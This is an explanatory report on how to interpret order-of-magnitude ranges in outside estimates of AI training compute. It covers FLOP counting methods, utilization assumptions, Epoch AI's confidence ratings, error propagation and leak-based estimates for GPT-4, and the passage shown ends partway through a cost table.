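# How to read order-of-magnitude ranges in estimates of AI training compute

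## What training compute is and how to read a range of it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It roughly measures the size of a training effort, and some laws place extra duties on developers who exceed a set amount. Developers used to publish the figure, or enough detail to work it out. Most of the leading ones no longer do, so the available figures for the largest models are outsiders' estimates, inferred from chips, money, test scores and stray remarks. Such an estimate may be wrong by a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction, so its range has to be read differently from the plus or minus three points on an opinion poll.

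### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes so many FLOP that people write the total as a power of ten. For example, 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten, an increase of one order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers. Someone who counts the combined step as one FLOP will report half the total for the same training run.

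FLOP/s is a speed, in operations per second, and is easy to confuse with FLOP, which is a number of operations. For example, *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, uses "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second and "TFLOPs" for trillions of operations, so the two differ only in the case of the last letter.

The amount of compute a training run uses is its speed multiplied by its time. OpenAI said that training ImageGPT, its 2020 model for generating pictures, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is the work one Nvidia V100 chip does in a day. Epoch AI's worked example uses the chip's peak speed, 125 trillion FLOP/s, and assumes a utilization of 0.3, meaning that the run achieved 30% of that speed. Runs fall short of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another.

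2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

One can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it processes. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so multiplying the three numbers gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ from the chip-hours. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the calculation for them includes only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters.

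### Which training counts

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. EngGPT2's developers counted 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pre-training and 3.6 × 10²⁰ for post-training, so post-training made up less than 1% of the total.

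One small model is weak evidence about the leading models. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. The recipe in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one pass through the network to generate each answer and another to score it with a reference copy of the model. By the usual counting, this raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to about ten, and a developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning may use a large part of its compute on it.

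Published comparisons of training compute do not always cover the same stages. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, leaves reinforcement learning out of its figure for that model. Its figure for a rival, MiniCPM5 2B, covers a middle stage of a trillion tokens but not the pre-training before it. The report's notes state both omissions, but a reader who sees only the chart could mistake the figures for comparable totals.

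Epoch AI defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning (further training after pre-training). Estimates normally cover only the final training run that produced the released model. They exclude experiments and abandoned runs, which can be expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run and another $2 million for finding good training settings.

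### Why outsiders want the figure and developers keep it back

Knowing how much compute went into training a model helps to predict its performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Governments use training compute to decide which rules apply to a model. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developers of EngGPT2 cite their total of 5.7 × 10²² to show that those duties do not apply to them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that a regulator who expects too few may not build the capacity to supervise them. Environmental researchers also estimate energy consumption from training compute.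 *Hugging Carbon* (2026) converts FLOP into energy at a typical efficiency when a developer has not named its hardware, and uses a cruder regression when the FLOP figure is missing too.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute in the GPT-4 Technical Report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report's charts plot compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so they show how much less compute the test models used, but not the absolute amount.

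Other companies have followed OpenAI in withholding training compute. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of the final run, and the developers of the models that probably used the most compute disclosed the least. AI21 Labs published a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but stopped disclosing it a year later. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies with very large investments in computing now see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold this information. That is conjecture, though it fits half of the reason OpenAI gave.

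Even developers that release a model's weights often don't clearly report its training compute. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 releases of open-weight and open-source models and found that two met its standard for stating final-run compute. Some of the other developers gave chip-hours or a compute budget but didn't explain how they had calculated it or which stage it covered. Epoch AI fills gaps in reported compute with its own estimates, and its database has compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models.

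### Why the errors multiply

Both ways of counting multiply their inputs, so an error in any one input changes the total by the same factor. If ImageGPT's utilization was really 0.5, the total rises by two-thirds, whatever the other inputs are. If three inputs are each too low by a factor of 2, the total is too low by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, doubling is always a step of 0.30, whether from 10²² to 2 × 10²² or from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶, and equal distances represent equal ratios. This is the main reason people plot compute estimates on a logarithmic scale. The other reason is that smaller runs stay visible beside the largest ones. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a linear axis long enough to include it, Llama 2 70B would sit less than 0.2% of the way along.

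Independent errors tend to partly cancel. Suppose an estimate multiplies three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, and their errors are independent. A factor of 2 is 0.30 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The total uncertainty is therefore √3 × 0.30 = 0.52, or a factor of about 3.3, compared with a factor of 8 if all three inputs were off by a factor of 2 in the same direction. This cancellation disappears when the errors share a cause, for example when one unreliable leak supplied both the number of chips and the length of the run.

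Epoch AI's documentation uses "±10x" to mean "within a factor of 10", so the range runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. A central estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. This is one order of magnitude each way and two from end to end, so the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. The phrase "uncertain by an order of magnitude" is ambiguous because some writers mean a factor of 10 each way, while others mean a factor of 10 from end to end, which is only about 3.2 each way.

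### What the three confidence ratings mean

Epoch AI labels the entries in its database Confident, Likely or Speculative. The database's public page, *AI Models*, explains these as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, "larger or smaller". The documentation gives the last factor as 31 (roughly 10 to the power 1.5) and, since a later revision, defines all three ranges as 90% intervals. Even if the estimators are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right, the true value will fall outside the range for about one entry in ten.

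A single confidence label covers compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three. This is usually compute, but an entry can also be Speculative because nobody knows how much data the developer used. GPT-4's entry is Speculative because of its compute, which Epoch AI estimated from secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

### Inside the range: the log-normal reading

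An interval has two ends and no information about what lies between them. Anyone who wants to calculate further has to assume a shape, and the common choice is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. The central estimate is then the median, with the truth as likely to lie above it as below. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. For an estimate within a factor of k, the standard deviation in powers of ten is therefore

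s = log₁₀(k) / 1.645

which gives about 0.29 for a factor of 3, 0.61 for 10 and 0.91 for 31.

| Rating | Within a factor of | Range around 10²⁵ FLOP | Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Half the probability lies within a factor of | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.29 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Likely | 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 0.61 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Speculative | about 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.91 | 4.1 | 9 |

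The log-normal shape is a convenience. Nobody has found that errors in compute estimates follow it, and Epoch AI's ratings fix only the ends of the interval. Epoch AI has made the same choice for other very uncertain quantities. Its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, uses a log-normal distribution for a number that came from an internal poll and has an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000. The choice has some justification, because the product of many independent unknowns tends towards a log-normal distribution. But many compute estimates depend on one or two unknowns, and these can be either-or questions. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported running one V100 chip for a week but did not give the number format or say whether they had used the chip's faster circuits, which could change the estimate by a factor of 4. The distribution there might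 have two peaks with little between them.

The last column of the table gives the ratio of mean to median, which matters when adding estimates together. A range that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale has a much longer upper half in plain FLOP, which raises the mean above the median. For example, if 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are equally likely, the median is 10²⁵ but the mean is 3.7 × 10²⁵. For a log-normal distribution, the ratio is exp((s × ln 10)² / 2), which gives the table's values of 1.25, 2.7 and 9. If ten models have Likely ratings and central estimates of 10²⁵ FLOP each, the central estimates add up to 10²⁶ FLOP, but the expected total is 2.7 × 10²⁶.

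I would trust the direction of that correction more than its size.

For a Speculative estimate, about two-thirds of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, which lies above the stated interval and depends entirely on the distribution's assumed shape. A developer has a limited number of chips, and a firm upper limit on the compute it could have used would greatly reduce the ninefold ratio of mean to median.

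### Error as time

Because training runs have grown so fast, a ratio between two amounts of compute also corresponds to a length of time. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, growth by a factor of k takes log(k) / log(5) years, so a factor of 3 takes about 8 months, a factor of 10 about 17 months and a factor of 31 about 26 months. The error can go in either direction, so a Likely estimate that puts a model exactly on the trend for its release date is also compatible with a run of the size typical 17 months earlier or later, a window of almost three years. The growth rate has its own 90% interval, from 4x to 6x a year, which changes the 17 months to between 15 and 20.

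## 2018 to 2022: estimates from published model details

In 2018 the developers of the largest AI models still described them in research papers, often in enough detail for an outsider to work out the training compute. OpenAI's blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*, did this for 15 systems. It found that training compute had grown about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

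OpenAI's researchers aimed for estimates correct within a factor of 2 to 3. For the older systems they added a year later, they aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because many of the papers left out hardware details. They also checked most of the original estimates with the papers' authors, which is no longer possible when a developer keeps the figure secret. This precision was good enough because an error of a factor of 3 hardly matters in a trend that rises 300,000-fold.

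Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, applied the same methods to 123 systems dating back to 1952. They expected most of their estimates to be accurate "within a factor of about two". This range is narrower than OpenAI's, but they did not say what share "most" meant, so it can't be read as a 90% interval. To allow for errors when fitting growth trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, and repeated the fit 1,000 times. This treats the errors as independent, so it does not capture errors that push many estimates in the same direction, such as consistently assuming too high a utilization.

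### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The first of OpenAI's two methods counts the operations that training must have required. A typical layer of a neural network multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running total. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

Training then needs a backward pass to work out how to change the parameters. Each layer has to calculate how the error depends on its own parameters, and also how it depends on the numbers that came in from the layer before, so that the earlier layer can do the same. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP per parameter. Changing the parameters themselves costs little, because developers do it once for a large batch of tokens. The total is 2 + 4 = 6:

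training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, measured the ratio of backward to forward operations in 13 image classifiers. The ratio was 2:1 in the layers that account for nearly all the computation and 1:1 for simpler operations, so the overall ratio was very close to 2:1. He first had to correct errors in the measuring software, and some networks still gave odd results.

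The formula works less well for small models. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, described a model with 213 million parameters, trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. The formula counts these parameters, but the model only looks them up and does no arithmetic on them. OpenAI's estimate for the same model was 7.7 × 10¹⁸, so all three figures are within a factor of 1.4.

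The formula also leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. These comparisons have no parameters, and they take more computation as the text gets longer. They made up about 2% of operations in pre-training the recent language model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the share would be larger for a model trained mostly on long documents.

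For a large model the calculation is short. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta published the same figure, which confirms the inputs. It is weak evidence for the formula, since Meta may well have used the same formula.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses only the active parameters. For each token, a small router picks a few of the model's many alternative blocks, called experts, and the others do no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Using the total would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 23.

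### From chips and time to FLOP

When a paper doesn't give the size of the model or the amount of data, it may still say which chips the developers used and for how long. The second method starts from those:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

The ImageGPT estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP came from this formula, but OpenAI published only the chip-days. The peak speed depends on the number format, or how many bits the chip uses for each number, which OpenAI did not state. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit format FP16 because a large company had trained the model in 2020. The utilization is also a guess. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, a guide that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues wrote alongside the 2022 paper, normally assumes 30% to 40%. For ImageGPT it uses 30%, because the V100 reaches its peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s only on calculations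 of certain shapes.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that method does not need a utilization figure. Parameters and tokens are usually exact numbers that the developer chose in advance. Utilization depends on how well the engineers spread the work over the chips, and few papers report it. OpenAI assumed 33% from its own experience, and Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The reported values they had collected varied more: 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard, 44% to 52% for a team trying to maximize utilization, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Assuming 30% for all four would give estimates within a factor of 2, though only just for LaMDA.

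### How closely the two methods agreed

OpenAI used both methods on the same system whenever the papers allowed it, and published its calculations for five systems. The table shows its results and the ratio of the larger figure to the smaller. The last column recalculates the ratio from the inputs that OpenAI listed.

| System | Operation count (FLOP) | Hardware count (FLOP) | Published ratio | Recalculated ratio |
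|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The estimates agree well, although some of the arithmetic is flawed. For Seq2Seq, a translation network, OpenAI's listed inputs multiply out to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1.5 times the published figure. The close match for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer, depends on a utilization of 50%. OpenAI usually assumed 33% but chose other values where it had more specific information. An outsider without that information would have found a ratio of 1.9.

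Sevilla and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison for "a few models" in their guide and found that the methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Their factor of two for the whole dataset is based on this comparison. This is reasonable evidence, because the two methods use mostly different inputs and would be unlikely to agree by chance. But the comparison was only possible for models whose papers described the network, the data and the hardware, and these are the easiest to estimate. Both methods can also give the same wrong total, for example if a paper leaves out a whole stage of training. A harder test would be to estimate a run from its paper and compare the result with the developer's logs. OpenAI's checks with authors come closest to this, but OpenAI didn't publish how far off its estimates were.

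A factor of two fairly describes the error in a compute estimate for a well-documented model from this period, but it was not meant for models whose developers have disclosed neither the network nor the hardware.

### Is 30% to 50% utilization a safe assumption?

Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization of large training runs. Some recently reported figures are higher, and others are lower.

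Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *Thomson*, which describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by training Qwen3.5-397B further. They calculated compute with the hardware formula, as the EU's guidelines for developers allow, and used a different utilization for each stage. All stages ran on Nvidia B200 chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilization | FLOP |
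|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 240 | 2.7 | 35% | 4.3 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 256 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The stage-by-stage figures give a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times the 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP that a uniform utilization of 30% would give. Even a uniform 50% would give only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the usual assumption can produce an estimate that is too low by more than a factor of 2.

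However, there are good reasons to doubt the 85%. Chen and colleagues write that they estimated utilization from measurements on a smaller version of the model, but their account of training compute doesn't explain what they measured. "Utilization" commonly means either the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that was achieved, which the hardware formula requires, or the share of time the chip was busy, which monitoring software often reports. Busy time can include time spent waiting for data from memory, so multiplying it by peak speed gives too high a total.

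In their guide, Sevilla and colleagues report utilization of at most 62% for training on many chips. On single chips, which don't have to wait for others, they measured between 30% and 75%, and they consider anything higher very unlikely. Engineers have become better at using chips efficiently since 2022, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives only 21% for pre-training on Nvidia B300 chips, using the same peak speed per chip as Chen and colleagues. The 85% therefore seems more likely to be the share of time the chips were busy, though the compute account doesn't settle this.

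An operation count could settle the first-stage estimate, but Chen and colleagues give only the formula for one, as a cross-check, and no result. With 17 billion active parameters, and ignoring attention, 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 2.5 trillion tokens in the first stage. If the real utilization was 30%, the model would have processed only about 0.9 trillion. The second stage of reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because measurements on the smaller model varied by 19 percentage points either side of 56%.

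Beam's 21% shows that the usual range can also be too high. That figure describes the run at a steady pace, and the average falls to 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. An estimator who knows only how long the whole run took should use the lower figure. *EngGPT2* reports about 250,000 A100 chip-hours and a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. At the chip's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, those hours could have produced 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so utilization was about 20%. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30% to 50% would have overestimated the total by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

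Developers also differ in which operations they count when they report utilization. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chip does 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Beam's developers leave out the repeated work, so their figure is consistent with the 6 × parameters × tokens formula. A developer who included it could report a figure up to a third higher for the same run.

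If Thomson's real utilization was as low as Beam's 18%, its training compute was 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The reported figure, 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, is 3.6 times as large, even though the developer published the number of chips and the length of every stage to the second.

### Errors that remain when the details are public

The number format can cause a larger error than utilization. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the chips researchers were using in 2018 had an average peak speed of about 9 trillion FLOP/s in the 32-bit format FP32 and 110 trillion in FP16, so choosing the wrong format could change an estimate by a factor of 12. Their rule was to assume FP32 for work before 2019 and the faster format for later models from big companies. For academic work, they suggested assuming the training software's default settings, after asking a few PhD students who seemed to leave those settings alone. Data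 sheets can also mislead, since the A100's includes speeds that assume many of the numbers are zero and can be skipped, which does not apply to ordinary training.

Repeated passes over the data are easy to miss. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so a count based only on the dataset's size would be 90 times too low. Google's Neural Machine Translation system was harder for OpenAI to estimate because the available hardware details were for a version that made about ten passes over its data. The production version made one pass over 100 to 1,000 times as much data, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by 32, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. This guess alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of about 3 either way, which is the upper limit of the error OpenAI was aiming for.

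Software that counts operations can give inconsistent or wrong results. Three of the packages that Hobbhahn tried count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, while Nvidia's profiling tool counts it as two. The Nvidia tool also missed some operations and counted another 16 times. For two of the 13 networks, it gave a utilization below 4%, which Hobbhahn attributed to miscounting.

Estimators also make mistakes. The guide by Sevilla and colleagues gives a wrong formula for convolution, the step that slides small filters across an image. In its worked example, an invented network that processes sequences of images, each of the step's 640,000 outputs needs 125 multiplications and 125 additions, for a total of 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per image. The guide gives 1.024 × 10¹², which is 6,400 times too high and makes the final total about 700 times too high. The later web version, Epoch AI's *Estimating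 training compute of deep learning models*, corrects the formula in its table but keeps the wrong result in the example, and the documentation for the database still has the old formula. There is no sign that the error changed the estimate for any real system, and it doesn't affect the formula for language models. But a reader who followed the example for an image model could get an estimate that is wrong by far more than any stated range allows.

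Finally, a developer can report all of its own training compute and still leave out most of the total if it started from another developer's model. The published figure for Thomson, 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, excludes the training of its base model, Qwen3.5-397B. Epoch AI includes a base model's pre-training in the total. Each trillion tokens used to train Qwen3.5-397B would add about 10²³ FLOP, so if Alibaba used ten trillion, Thomson's total under Epoch AI's definition would be about three times the published figure.

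## 2023 and 2024: estimates from reported hardware, cost and comparisons

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or hardware, so neither counting method could use published inputs. Outsiders used the same formulas but took the inputs from leaks, remarks about cost and comparisons with other models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and several later estimates depend on that figure.

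### The hardware behind the GPT-4 estimate

Epoch AI based the figure on secondhand reports, the most detailed of which came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that their information came "from many sources", which they did not name. Only subscribers could read the technical details, but by the next day someone had posted them on Twitter and Pastebin.

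According to the leaked details, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at a utilization of 32% to 36%. At the A100's peak speed, the middle of each range gives:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The leak gave the total as 2.15 × 10²⁵. A utilization of 33% would give Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI's other inputs were probably close to these. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. The number of chips can be roughly calculated from the cost of GPT-4's hardware, which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated at $800 million in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford. They priced an A100 at $15,000 in 2020, then multiplied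 chip prices by about 1.66 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network. This comes to about $30,600 per chip, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 chips.

Other reports give the same length for the run but differ on the number of chips or the total compute. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also from SemiAnalysis, repeats the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ but gives about 20,000 chips. *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), a post by the programmer George Hotz, gives 3 × 10²⁵ for 25,000 chips. The last column of the table shows the utilization that each set of figures requires.

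| Source | A100 chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Required utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked details, 2023 | 25,000 | 90 to 100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 32% to 35% |
| geohot | 25,000 | about 90 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 49% |
| Patel and Nishball | 20,000 | 90 to 100 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 40% to 44% |

A separate leak, about OpenAI's finances, gives a rough upper limit on GPT-4's training compute. According to *Report on frontier model training*, OpenAI projected spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. At the price of $1 per A100-hour assumed in the SemiAnalysis leak and a utilization of 34%, the whole budget would have bought about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate.

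The top of GPT-4's Speculative range is 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 31 times the central estimate. To reach that figure, OpenAI would have had to pay much less than $1 per chip-hour or spend far more than it had projected. The upper end of the range is therefore much less plausible than the rating alone suggests.

### A second count from the same leak

The leak also included enough detail for an operation count. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and 13 trillion training tokens. GPT-4 uses two experts for each token, or 222 billion parameters:

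6 × 222 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The layers that every token passes through add to this count. The 16 experts account for 1.776 trillion of the "about 1.8 trillion" parameters, and because that figure is rounded, the shared layers could have up to about 70 billion. If they had 54 billion, the count would be 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the leaked total.

This agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement between methods that OpenAI found for AlexNet and other early systems. Both sets of inputs came from one leak, and the leaked utilization was probably not a measurement. Someone who already has a total from parameters and tokens can divide it by the chips' peak output over the training days to get a utilization. Multiplying that utilization by the peak output of the same chips over the same days then gives the original total, whether or not it is right.

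The numbers fit this explanation. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the peak output of 25,000 A100s over 100 and 90 days gives utilization of 32% and 35%, almost exactly the leaked range. When SemiAnalysis later reduced the number of chips by a fifth, the total stayed the same. If GPT-4 was actually trained on 6.5 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion, both calculations would be too high by a factor of 2 and would still agree.

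A model's inner structure can change the compute estimate even when the total number of parameters is nearly the same. According to a rumour Hotz shared in June 2023, GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which gives nearly the same total as the later leak. But if the model used two of these larger experts for each token, training it on the same data would have needed 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the AI software project PyTorch, said he "might have heard the same", but he could have had a second source or heard the same gossip.

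### Combining uncertain inputs

The spread between reports is not a 90% interval, because reporters may repeat one another. An estimator has to judge how wrong each input could be and then combine the judgments. For independent errors, the square-root rule from the start of the report works with inputs of unequal uncertainty:

log k = √((log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + (log k₃)²)

Here k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the factors within which each input is accurate, and k is the factor for the total. Suppose GPT-4's chip count, run length and utilization are accurate within factors of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.4, each as a 90% interval. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 0.18, 0.11 and 0.15. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.26, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8. The range around 2.1 × 10²⁵ is then 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁵.

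A common shortcut is to multiply all the low values for one end of the range and all the high values for the other. This gives a factor of 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.4 = 2.7, and a range from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inputs are independent and log-normal, this range should contain the true value about 99.5% of the time, so it is much too wide for a 90% interval. The difference can matter because only the wider range extends below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

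The largest uncertainty accounts for most of the sum of squares. Learning the exact length of the run would reduce the overall factor only from 1.8 to 1.7, so an estimator would do better to look for evidence about the chips.

If one mistake pushed all three inputs in the same direction, the factor would be 2.7. But errors with a shared cause can also offset each other. If SemiAnalysis calculated GPT-4's utilization from a fixed total and overstated the number of chips, it would have understated the utilization by the same factor, and the product would be unchanged.

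The formula also leaves out the chance that the leak was wrong. Suppose that chance is one in five, and that if the leak was wrong, the estimate is only accurate within a factor of 10. The 90% interval then widens from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.7. These assumptions are illustrative, but an estimate from one unverified source should have a wider range than the uncertainty in its inputs alone would give.

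### Monte Carlo simulation

The square-root rule is exact only for a product of independent log-normal inputs. Estimators often use a Monte Carlo simulation for more complicated calculations. A computer draws a random value for each input from its assumed distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results is the 90% interval.

Cottier and colleagues used this method to find the uncertainty in their estimates of what training runs cost. Their preferred measure was amortized cost, the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus the cost of energy. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones appear. For a run of a given length in chip-hours:

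amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss that corresponds to 28%. The simulation used normal distributions for utilization and the depreciation rate, and log-normal distributions for everything else. The table shows the main input and output uncertainties. TPUs are Google's own AI chips and have no sale price.

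| Quantity | Input or result | 90% interval relative to the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a GPU, such as the A100 | input | within a factor of 2 |
| Cost of a TPU | input | within a factor of 4 |
| Training chip-hours | input | within a factor of 3 |
| Server price relative to chip price | input | 0.8 to 1.3 times |
| Cost of buying the hardware, GPUs | result | 0.5 to 2 times |
| Cost of buying the hardware, TPUs | result | 0.2 to 4 times |
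| Amortized cost and energy, GPUs | result | 0.3 to 4 times |
| Amortized cost and energy, TPUs | result | 0.2 to 5 times |

The square-root rule nearly reproduces the result for amortized GPU costs. Combining the factor of 3 for chip-hours, the factor of 2 for price and the smaller uncertainty in server costs gives a factor of 3.8, whereas multiplying the extremes would give 7.6. The simulation handles the details better, but its results are no more reliable than the input ranges, which Cottier and colleagues describe as rough estimates. For server costs, they chose an interval wider than the range of values they had found, which is sensible with only a few values.

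They compared their estimates with real costs for two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, 2.8 times their amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM-176B, an open model from a large research collaboration, the final run's share of the project's budget was about $1.2 million, 1.5 times their estimate of $0.8 million. Both real costs are within the stated range, but two cases are too few to show whether nine in ten would be. Both were also higher than estimated, which would be a concern if other models showed the same pattern.

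### From dollars to FLOP

Cottier and colleagues went from chip-hours to dollars. If a developer reveals what a run cost but not how much hardware it used, an outsider can reverse the calculation:

training compute = cost / price per chip-hour × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilization

The cost and the price have to describe the same thing. Reported costs for GPT-4 vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The last column of the table shows the training compute implied by each cost, assuming $1 per A100-hour and 34% utilization.

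| What the cost covers | Cost of GPT-4 | Source | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of hardware value in the final run, plus energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
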